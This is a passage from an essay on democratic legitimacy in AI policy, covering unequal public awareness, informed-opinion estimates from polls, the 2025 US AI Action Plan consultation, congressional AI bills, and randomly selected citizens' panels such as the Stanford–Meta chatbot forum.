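Dahl asked for equal opportunities to learn, which people can have without ending up equally informed. People are free to spend their evenings on other things, and nobody has wronged them if they end up knowing less about AI than a neighbor who reads about it every night. Almost anyone with an internet connection has access to free courses, public libraries and many articles. People who ignore these resources resemble the board member who stopped listening.

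This is the most damaging objection to the argument, because most of the evidence for unequal awareness concerns what people know, while the argument also depends on what opportunities they have to learn. Some of the difference surely comes from choice. But Dahl wrote of "effective" opportunities, and a formally available opportunity may be of little use to some people. Finland's free course takes 30 to 60 hours, which a night-shift nurse with small children may not have. In the German search experiment, less educated people accepted the invitation to look things up but learned less than others did.

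No study has measured how much of the gap in understanding AI risk comes from choice and how much from lack of time, schooling or clear explanations. The claim about unequal opportunity is therefore plausible but unproven, and the conclusion that depends on it is no more certain.

The remedy is easier to identify than the size of the problem. A government could put a short, plain account of the main choices where people will come across it, as some states do when they mail voters a pamphlet about ballot measures, and let people ignore it. It doesn't have to make everyone equally knowledgeable. Someone who received the account and threw it away would have much less ground for complaint.

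### More votes for the informed

If uninformed authorization is defective, a government might try to fix it by listening only to informed people. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends something close to this in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right not to be subject to important decisions made by incompetent people, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence. He is therefore open to *epistocracy*, in which political power depends partly on knowledge, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

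Brennan and Dahl agree that voters know too little. Brennan argues that uninformed voters wrong the people on whom they impose their choices, while Dahl argues that a society wrongs its uninformed members if it denies them a fair chance to learn. The argument from unequal awareness relies on Dahl's view, so by its own reasoning, taking power away from the uninformed would wrong them further.

Many people also consider democracy the best form of government because it gives everyone an equal say, even if it doesn't make the best decisions, as Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*. Christiano thinks that if a legislature barred even one innocent citizen from voting in one or two elections, that alone could justify overturning its decision. Giving extra votes to test-takers would publicly treat some people's judgment as worth less.

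Brennan could reply that a single vote has almost no effect on the outcome, so a person loses little if their vote counts for less, while bad policy may do great harm. This reply is stronger when the stakes are higher, and few stakes are higher than extinction. But rulers have long claimed that most people are unfit to govern, and Dahl observed that when they failed to persuade people of this, they usually turned to force. People with extra power would also have an interest in writing a test that favored them.

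Bryson Gillette's results show that the choice of test for who counts as "informed" could largely determine AI policy. High scorers wanted tighter control of AI than the public as a whole. But 46 percent of people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of people who worked in AI. The scoring groups also differed demographically. Seventy-two percent of high scorers were white and nearly half were 55 or older, while low scorers were younger and more often Black or Hispanic.

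### The case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, accepts democracy but criticizes the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks such participation often duplicates the work of existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators. It also takes time and money, which can create injustices of its own, and participants may overlook moral problems that don't affect them. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

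His point about cost fits the evidence on unequal awareness. If every decision about AI had a public meeting, people with free evenings and confidence in speaking would attend most of them, and a government could hear even more from those it already hears. Participation is therefore a poor remedy unless organizers recruit and pay people who would otherwise stay away.

The claim that existing institutions already provide enough democratic control over AI is less convincing for the largest risks. Mousicos reports that the Trump administration had largely backed away from federal regulation of AI. A legislature that could regulate superintelligence but hasn't tried gives citizens little control over it. Himmelreich also argues that the call for participation does not answer a real demand for legitimation. That may be true of music recommendations, which users can turn off. It is much harder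 to defend for a system that could kill people who never used it, because imposing a deadly risk on others is a standard example of something that needs justification.

Much of his case is compatible with the argument from unequal awareness, which concerns a few very large decisions. Citizens can authorize a government to permit or forbid superintelligence, and understand roughly what they are authorizing, without helping to decide how a chatbot should phrase its answers.

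### Doing nothing is also a policy

A government that passes no law on superintelligence lets companies build it without the public's consent. A ban would also lack that consent. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for strong public buy-in before governments lift a prohibition, but not before they impose one.

One reason to treat the two differently is that a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave a patient alone. A company that exposes the world to a new danger resembles the surgeon who operates. According to Hardin, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

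The comparison fails when a patient wants the operation. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58 percent of adults thought ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A man with an incurable illness might accept a considerable risk for a chance at treatment, and a ban would take that choice away from him without his consent. His neighbor might refuse the same risk for her children. If each of them had a veto, the government could neither allow nor forbid superintelligence.

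Consent alone can't settle a choice like this, but Dahl's criterion of agenda control offers some guidance. It requires that citizens always remain able to change their policies. That favors a ban over extinction, since a later legislature can repeal a ban. The criterion favors a ban less clearly if Ball is right that enforcement would take a global body with almost unchecked power, which might be very hard to dismantle. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing to a ban that expires after a few years unless their legislatures vote to renew it, with the arguments on both sides published before each vote.

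## Would opinion about AI change if everyone were equally informed?

Unequal knowledge of AI would weaken consent even if it did not change what people want, because governments owe citizens a fair chance to learn. The case against it is stronger if ignorance also distorts public opinion, because a government that followed the polls might then adopt policies its citizens would reject if they knew more. Political scientists look for such distortion with an *informed-opinion estimate*, a statistical estimate of what the public would think if everyone knew as much as the best informed.

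### How the estimate works

The simplest version looks only at well-informed people and assumes that everyone else would agree with them if they knew as much. This assumption can be badly wrong if the well informed differ from everyone else in more than knowledge. Imagine a town where half the adults rent their homes and half own them, and the council proposes a rent subsidy.

| Invented figures | Share who are well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest | Support now |
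|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20% | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Owners | 60% | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| Whole town | 40% | 42.5% | 53% | 49% |

If everyone became well informed and answered like the well-informed people in their own group, 80 percent of renters and 30 percent of owners would support the subsidy. Support in the whole town would rise from 49 to 55 percent, a majority. Only 42.5 percent of people who are already well informed support the subsidy, because three-quarters of them are owners. Looking only at that figure would make it seem that informing everyone would turn the town against the subsidy.

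Researchers do the same thing with many characteristics at once:

1. They start with a survey that records people's opinions, their knowledge of politics, and characteristics such as age, sex and income.
2. They fit a model that predicts opinion from knowledge and the other characteristics, and let knowledge affect different groups differently.
3. They use the model to predict each person's opinion again, with the same characteristics but the highest level of knowledge.
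4. They average the predictions and compare the result with the original poll.

With a single characteristic, the model might be

Pᵢ = F(a + b·Kᵢ + c·Xᵢ + d·Kᵢ·Xᵢ).

Pᵢ is the chance that person *i* favors the subsidy, Kᵢ is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and Xᵢ is 1 for a renter and 0 for an owner. F converts the sum into a probability, as in the 41-issue study. With the *d* term, knowledge can make renters more favorable and owners less so. In the third step, the researchers set K to 1 for everyone, which gives F(a + b + (c + d)·Xᵢ).

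### Elections, polls and specific facts

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He tested two arguments that voters' ignorance does little harm. One was that voters can use shortcuts, as Californians did in the insurance votes of 1988. The other was that individual mistakes might cancel out in a large electorate, an idea that goes back to the French theorist Condorcet. If 101 jurors each have a 55 percent chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. But mistakes do not cancel out if thousands of voters see the same advertisement and make the same mistake.

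Individual voters' actual chance of choosing a candidate differed from their "fully informed" chance by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these errors canceled out, but the popular vote still differed from the estimated informed result by an average of three points, according to Bartels's later essay *The Irrational Electorate*, and the errors tended to favor incumbents.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from American election surveys of 1988 and 1992. He found that surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in a society because people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. In the invented town, for example, most renters lack information that would make them more favorable, so the poll understates how favorable renters would be if they had it.

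Both studies compare people who already differ in knowledge, and no model can account for every other difference between them. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, avoided this problem by giving randomly chosen respondents specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or falling, and comparing their views with those of people who had not received them. The facts changed many people's opinions, and measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect. The effect was largest among people who already knew the most about politics. Giving everyone the same fact may therefore not benefit them equally, just as the same invitation to search online did not benefit everyone equally in Germany.

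### What Pew's figures imply

Pew's February 2026 survey provides the data for the simplest version of the estimate for AI. Gottfried and colleagues report how adults expected AI to affect society over the next 20 years, broken down by how much they had heard about AI.

| Expected effect on society | All adults | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing | Change if everyone answered like those who had heard a lot |
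|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% | 20% | 13% | 10% | +4 points |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 32% | 31% | 14% | +1 point |
| Negative | 40% | 39% | 41% | 25% | −1 point |
| Not sure | 13% | 8% | 16% | 50% | −5 points |

The negative share would change by only one point, which is well within the margin of error. The main effect would be that fewer people are unsure, with slightly more optimists. Pessimists would still outnumber optimists, but by about two to one instead of two and a half to one. The result is similar when people consider how AI will affect them personally. The negative share would not change, while the unsure share would fall by 7 points and the positive share would rise by 6.

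People who had heard nothing about AI are the hardest to describe, because only 127 of them took the survey. After weighting, they provide about as much information as 97 people chosen at random, so the 95 percent margin of error is up to 10 points. Between 40 and 60 percent of this group were probably unsure, compared with 16 percent of those who had heard a little.

The imprecision has little effect on the total because only 3 percent of adults had heard nothing. If this group answered like people who had heard a lot, the unsure share of all adults would fall by 0.03 × (50 − 8) = 1.3 points. The same change among those who had heard a little would lower it by another 0.48 × (16 − 8) = 3.8 points, which is most of the combined drop.

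### Why this is not the effect of awareness

The Pew calculation is like judging the invented town by its well-informed residents, most of whom are owners. Adults who have heard a lot about AI are richer, younger and more often male than other adults. Forty-eight percent of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 35 percent of those aged 65 or older, so being younger should make the aware group more pessimistic. But upper-income adults and men are less pessimistic than lower-income adults and women, so being richer and more male should make the group less pessimistic. These differences could hide a sizable effect, in either direction, of hearing more about AI.

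A rough check is to ask how much of the difference between income groups awareness could explain. If only awareness mattered, the share expecting a positive effect would be

- lower income: 0.44 × 20 + 0.50 × 13 + 0.06 × 10 = 15.9 percent
- upper income: 0.60 × 20 + 0.39 × 13 + 0.01 × 10 = 17.2 percent

That is a gap of about 1 point, but the actual gap is 9 points (14 and 23 percent). The same calculation predicts almost no gap in negative expectations, but 40 percent of lower-income adults and 33 percent of upper-income adults expect a negative effect. Most of the disagreement between income groups would probably remain if they had all heard the same amount about AI. This is not surprising, since a warehouse worker and an owner of shares in a robotics company have different things to gain and lose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that education and income were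 related to people's preferences about regulation even after accounting for their knowledge of AI, the risk they saw in it, and their trust in government and technology firms.

A researcher with each respondent's answers could instead run the full model and compare people of the same age, sex and income. That still would not show whether awareness causes optimism, because people who are already excited about AI may read about it more.

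### Informed about what?

Having "heard a lot" about AI is also a poor measure of being well informed, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In Bryson Gillette's poll, if everyone answered like the people who knew most about what AI can do, the share "not bought in" to superhuman AI would rise by 8 points. Using Pew's 2022 quiz about everyday uses of AI would move the estimate in the opposite direction, because high scorers were less worried than low scorers.

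These surveys asked about different things in different years, so they do not contradict one another. But an estimate of informed opinion on AI policy should use a knowledge test that covers both the benefits and the dangers of AI.

Well-informed people also make mistakes, which carry over into the estimate. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had worsened under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. Such errors are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general. He also describes research on the 2000 election, in which the candidates disagreed about privatizing Social Security, the public pension program. Voters who learned the candidates' positions mostly adopted the view of the candidate they already supported. If the parties split over AI, better-informed voters might simply be better at repeating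 their own party's position.

### Balanced briefings on AI

Giving people balanced information before asking for their views avoids some of these problems. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conducted in July and August 2025, 1,202 adults read briefings on proposals, and arguments for and against them, before answering. Experts from each side had reviewed the material. One proposal was a treaty, enforced by an international agency, to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The University of Maryland reports that 74 percent favored it, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats.

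This survey is better evidence of considered opinion than an ordinary poll, because respondents had at least seen the strongest arguments against the treaty. But everyone got the briefing, so the survey cannot show how much the briefing changed anyone's mind. Support was 81 percent in 2024, but the two figures alone don't show whether opinion fell or the samples differed. The participants also came from online panels that people choose to join.

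Information may affect what people know about regulation more than whether they support it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a model of which survey answers depend directly on which others. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of EU regulation, but neither interest nor searching was directly linked to support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought existing rules went far enough. The study was not an experiment either, but its results agree with Pew's figures, in which people who had heard more about AI were more decided but about equally worried.

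*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a survey experiment scheduled for June 2026, has a stronger design. It randomly assigns participants to watch one of three videos and, separately, to receive different information about capital. One of its outcomes is an index of support for AI regulation.

To learn whether equal information would bring education groups closer, researchers also have to compare its effect on graduates and on everyone else, which takes a large sample. Suppose 1,200 people take part, half of them graduates, and half of each education group receives a briefing, making four groups of 300. The margin of error for the difference between the two effects is up to 1.96 × √(4 × 0.25/300), or 11 points. A briefing could raise support for a safety law by 10 points among graduates and not at all among other people, and researchers might not detect the difference. Reducing the margin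 to 5 points would take about 6,150 participants.

### Agreement on pace

On some questions about AI, groups that differ in awareness already agree. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 Americans surveyed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

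In Pew's February survey, 61 to 65 percent of each age group said AI was advancing too quickly. Awareness varied much more, especially between young and old. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to have heard a lot about AI (53 to 45 percent).

The majority does not seem to come from pushing undecided people to pick an answer. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16 percent chose a "not sure" option and 63 percent still said "too quickly," almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll.

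This agreement removes one worry about unequal awareness. If a government hears more from Democrats than from Republicans because more Democrats follow AI news, it will overestimate the size of the majority but still identify the majority view correctly, because any weighted average of 76 and 54 percent is above half. The Republican figure is close enough to 50 that sampling error could matter, but YouGov (2026) found a larger Republican majority of 66 percent around the start of June.

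Agreement among groups does not prove that the public would keep its view if it knew more, since every group might be missing the same facts. The "too fast" side would have to fall by 14 points to lose its majority, which means more than a fifth of its supporters would have to drop that view. That is far more than the average three-point shift Bartels estimated for presidential elections. But opinions about AI may be easier to change than votes, because AI is a newer subject and voters have known the parties for decades.

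People who agree that AI is moving too fast may still want different policies. They may fear for their jobs, their children or human survival, and each fear suggests different laws. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully, but voters were divided over who should oversee it, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Choosing among these takes more knowledge than wanting a slower pace, so unequal awareness is more likely to affect that choice.

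Citizens who agree about AI still need a way to act on that agreement. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. Voters who follow AI policy closely can judge candidates by their records on safety tests or liability instead of by party.

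## Who is heard in AI policy: the 2025 US consultation

Voters who cannot find a candidate to represent them on AI can still write to the government. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the next month the White House asked the public for ideas. About 10,000 people and organizations replied. Comparing their comments with the finished plan gives some idea of whose wishes became policy, but it doesn't always show why.

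### How the call worked

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) appeared on February 6 in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Comments closed on March 15, which gave people at most 37 days to reply. There was no draft to comment on, and officials did not have to respond to the comments. When an agency makes a regulation, by contrast, it usually publishes a draft and must answer significant criticisms of it.

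Commenting was free but required some knowledge. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) sent people to the Federal Register's website, which few people probably visit except for work. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the notice's topics included data centers, chips, open-source development and government purchasing. *Request for Information*, a guide from the advocacy group CAIDP, advised people to study the notice closely and learn about earlier executive orders. A home health aide who feared for her job could have said so in two sentences, but she would have struggled to say which office should respond and how.

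The wording of NITRD's *Request for Information* also favored some answers. It asked for actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering companies. People who wanted AI development to slow down could submit comments, but they would have had to dispute the goal of the request. Dahl's criterion of agenda control applies because the government had chosen the goal before it asked for comments on how to reach it.

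### Who wrote

IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank analysis, found that individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 comments, or 93 percent. About 95 percent of them wrote about AI and copyright, often about how AI affects artists. That leaves fewer than 500 who wrote about other topics, including jobs, privacy and loss of control.

The mix of respondents depends heavily on who publicizes a consultation and what people are worried about at the time. Individuals made up only 36 percent of respondents to an Australian consultation on AI, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares three countries. A later American call for ideas on AI research drew just 333 responses (NITRD). But officials had promised to consider the earlier comments again, so some people may have seen no need to write twice.

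The 10,068 comments are not a representative snapshot of American opinion, because people chose whether to write, although *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), describes them as one. Artists and their supporters dominated the consultation far more than they would a cross-section of the public. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a random-sample survey, 43 percent of adults expected AI to harm the creative arts, compared with 58 percent for jobs and 69 percent for privacy.

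Analysts also disagree about how many comments contained anything useful. IFP considered over 90 percent of the individual comments extremely short and non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments and discarded only 485 of the whole set as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" A comment that AI companies should not use an illustrator's work without permission contains no legal analysis, but it makes clear what the writer wants. An official who skipped all such comments would have heard almost entirely from organizations.

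### Who comments on regulations

None of these analyses breaks the individuals down by education, income or sex. About 40 percent of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, so guessing sex from first names would miss them.

Research on other consultations suggests who is likely to be missing. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick matched people who spoke at housing and planning meetings in Massachusetts to voter records and found that speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners. Attending a meeting takes more effort than sending an email, so the difference may be smaller for online comments.

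Individuals who comment on federal rules often have less effect than organizations. *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (Cuéllar, 2005) examined comments on three federal regulations and found that ordinary people raised relevant concerns, but agencies were more likely to accept suggestions from sophisticated commenters. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from the 1990s and early 2000s. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

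Both studies concern formal rules, where commenters can ask for changes to a particular paragraph. Officials writing a broad plan have more freedom to ignore all the comments.

### Whose requests resemble the plan

Companies' requests differed. Carvão and colleagues found that OpenAI, Meta, Google and several venture capital firms wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and voluntary standards. Anthropic was unusual in asking the government to require safety tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. Civil rights groups asked for audits to detect discrimination and for ways to compensate people harmed by AI systems.

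The White House published its 28-page plan on July 23, 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the 755 comments from organizations. The table combines IAPP's findings with those of IFP and Carvão and colleagues.

| Request | Who made it | In the July 2025 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more energy for data centers | AI companies, industry associations | Yes, beyond what commenters suggested |
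| AI education and job training | Universities, Amazon, Google | Yes |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google, venture capital firms | Partly: agencies may limit funding to states with restrictive rules |
| Protection from AI training on copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals, many organizations | No mention of copyright |
| A national privacy law | Many organizations | No |
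| Safeguards on high-risk uses | Civil rights groups and many others | No binding safeguards |

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar result by a different method, using software to find the main topics in the comments and the plan. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

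The plan therefore looks much closer to what companies asked for than to what individuals did, but this doesn't prove that the companies' comments shaped the plan. The president had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI before anyone commented, and companies may have asked for things they expected to get. IAPP also found that a campaign against "woke AI" became a top priority although only a few organizations had asked for it. Several companies wanted clear permission to train AI on copyrighted work, which the plan doesn't give, though Trump argued in a speech that copyright enforcement should not go too far.

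Officials could also reply that voters had elected Trump, who had promised during his campaign to repeal President Biden's order on AI. People whose candidate loses should expect some policies to go against them. This is a good defense of the plan's broad direction but a weaker defense of its details, because AI rarely decides how people vote. AI still came last in the 13-issue poll that Gold described almost two years later.

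### Do richer people get the policies they want?

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), is the best-known evidence that American governments listen to some people more than others. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about whether people favored a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among affluent people, whose incomes were higher than those of 90 percent of Americans. They also counted how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed it.

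Their model was, in simplified form,

chance of adoption = a + 0.03 · (middle-income support) + 0.76 · (affluent support) + 0.56 · (interest-group support),

with each kind of support on a scale from 0 to 1. With the other two held constant, going from the least to the most support among middle-income people raised the chance of adoption by only about 3 percentage points. When one in five affluent people favored a change, the government adopted it about 18 percent of the time. When four in five did, the figure was about 45 percent.

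Critics point out that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the majorities of the two groups agreed in about 90 percent of cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle group 47 percent. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the two groups may have done equally well. When two groups' opinions move together, it is also hard to determine statistically which of them the government is following.

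Gilens and Page replied that middle-income people have no influence of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. By Christiano's standard of public equality, that is a serious failing because it denies them an equal say. The critics' method also counts two groups as agreeing when 51 percent of one and 95 percent of the other support a policy, which hides the difference in how widely each group wants it. But the critics' results show that government by the affluent would often produce the same laws as government by the middle class.

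The critics' point about agreement seems to hold for AI so far. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Institute for Family Studies, June 2025) reports opposition at all income levels to a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (CISSM, 2025) reports that majorities in both parties supported five proposals to regulate AI, although the Action Plan had opposed regulation weeks earlier. The larger divide in 2025 was between the public and the AI industry, so Gilens and Page's finding about interest groups is more relevant than their finding about income.

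Data centers are an exception. According to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, 79 percent of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed them in summer 2026, compared with 37 percent of those with a high-school degree. The gap had grown from 24 points in December 2025 to 42. Officials who listened mainly to educated people would have good reason to slow construction, and people with less schooling might then lose building jobs they wanted.

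### Four proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward proposals much stricter than anything in the Action Plan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes a fourth in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect |
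|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | Independent evaluation of advanced AI, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government testers inside companies, safety standards, and possible limits on how fast AI improves |
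| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a regulator sets safety rules |

None is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

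No published poll seems to have measured how many Americans have heard of any of the four, overall or by education, income or sex. The closest figures cover broader subjects. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 28 percent of respondents had heard a lot about concerns over AI and 11 percent had heard nothing. Among independents, 23 percent had heard nothing, compared with 8 percent of Democrats. The Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 15 percent of voters were following news about the government's own use of AI very closely. Probably far fewer people can name a particular bill.

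Support for a bill in a poll does not show that voters knew about it beforehand. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent of voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill, but they may have first heard of it from the pollster. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it.

Even asking whether people have heard of a bill by name could mislead, so pollsters should ask what the bill would do. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Someone who heard about the bill in July and stopped following the news might now be wrong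 about one of its most important features.

The wording of a question matters even more when few people know the subject. In November 2025, the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an industry group, asked voters to choose between a single national AI policy and separate state policies, and 71 percent chose the national one. The figure was 75 percent "after learning more," which meant answering a series of questions that mostly presented arguments for a national policy. The Annenberg survey let people answer that they weren't sure whether federal or state government should take the lead, and a third did. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 42 percent were unsure. TechNet's question did not offer that option, and a lobbyist could present the result to Congress as evidence that an informed public demands a national policy.

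### Lack of knowledge and lack of power

The proposed ten-year block on state AI laws shows how people can lose influence because they can't object to a measure they don't know about. The House passed it on May 22, 2025, inside a large budget bill, and the Institute for Family Studies says Americans were unaware of it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said she had not known the block was in it. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, after state officials of both parties and many advocacy groups objected. Organizations that track legislation can therefore protect people who don't, at least when the organizations want the same thing.

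Thousands of artists wrote to the White House. They knew about the consultation and what they wanted, yet the plan doesn't mention copyright. More knowledge of policy might have made their comments more useful to officials, but civil rights groups sent detailed, expert comments and still got no binding safeguards. Neither group lacked awareness, so better public education about AI would not have solved the problem for either of them.

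Money can also buy much of the knowledge that makes a comment persuasive. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, a study of comments on financial rules by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that wealthier organizations were more likely to take part and to get the changes they asked for, apparently in large part because they could afford legal and technical experts. Companies can also spend on elections. Gold notes that Alex Bores, whose new organization commissioned the poll on 13 issues, was a top target of the AI industry when he ran for Congress and lost. In a poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 81 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

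Lower-income Americans usually have heard less about AI and have less money to give to groups that would speak for them. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes to their lack of influence over AI policy. Researchers could learn more by offering randomly chosen community groups expert help with comments and checking whether agencies adopt more of these groups' suggestions than those of similar groups without help.

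Governments can also pay for participation directly. California's utility regulator compensates consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, which lets them hire lawyers and economists to argue against the utilities. A similar program for AI rules would help organizations that already know what they want, but it would do little for a warehouse worker who has never heard of the rules unless one of those organizations asked her opinion.

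## Randomly selected citizens' panels on AI

Officials can also find out what people such as warehouse workers think about AI rules by holding a *citizens' panel*. Organizers pick members of the public at random, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and publish their views. Members need no prior knowledge of AI and don't have to come across a notice in the Federal Register to take part. Panels appeal to theorists who think legitimacy comes from reasoned discussion among equals, since a whole country can't hold such a discussion together.

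### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing one kind of panel, the *deliberative poll*, in the late 1980s to find out what people would think about a subject after considering it properly. Colorado Politics (2026) quotes him as saying that in deliberation "people do not just acquire information, they gain access to arguments" for and against a proposal.

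Organizers first survey a sample of the public and invite some of the respondents to take part. Those who accept receive a briefing paper with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with different views check the paper for balance beforehand. Members discuss the proposals in small groups, where a moderator keeps the discussion moving and encourages quiet people to speak. Each group also agrees on questions, which experts with competing views answer in front of all the members. Members don't have to reach agreement, and at the end they take the original survey again.

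To allow for other changes in opinion, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating. The estimated effect is

effect of deliberation = (members' change) − (control group's change).

### Stanford and Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a weekend of online deliberation about AI chatbots with people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta presumably paid for it, since the forum was part of its own consultation program and Meta chose the countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part and another 1,108 formed the control groups.

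YouGov had interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels, which people choose to join. About a third were interested in the forum, and 9.4 percent of all those interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results and consider them valid for each country's whole population. But about 60 percent of the American members had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Pew surveyed American adults more than two years later and found that a smaller share used chatbots, so the American members were probably much more interested in AI than other Americans.

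Participants discussed questions such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, sound human or take part in a romance. None of the proposals concerned safety tests or loss of control.

| Share in favor, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
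| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Limit chatbots to friendship, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |

Members became less accepting of practices hidden from the user and more accepting of almost anything the user had been told about. Not all of these changes came from deliberation. American members' support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so deliberation lowered support by about 0.6 points.

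Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 144 effects were statistically significant, when about seven would be expected by chance. In the United States only four of 36 were significant, so most American opinions about chatbots hardly moved. The comparison is also imperfect, because 74 percent of the control group finished the study but only 39 percent of the people invited to deliberate did. Those who spent a weekend deliberating may have been more open to changing their minds than those who didn't.

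Meta did not commit to any of the results. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said that the findings "can help plan for future work" and that members' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5 percent. The only matching figure in Stanford's results is the rise in the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (make things up), which is a gain in knowledge rather than a change of perspective.

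### Belgium's panel of 60

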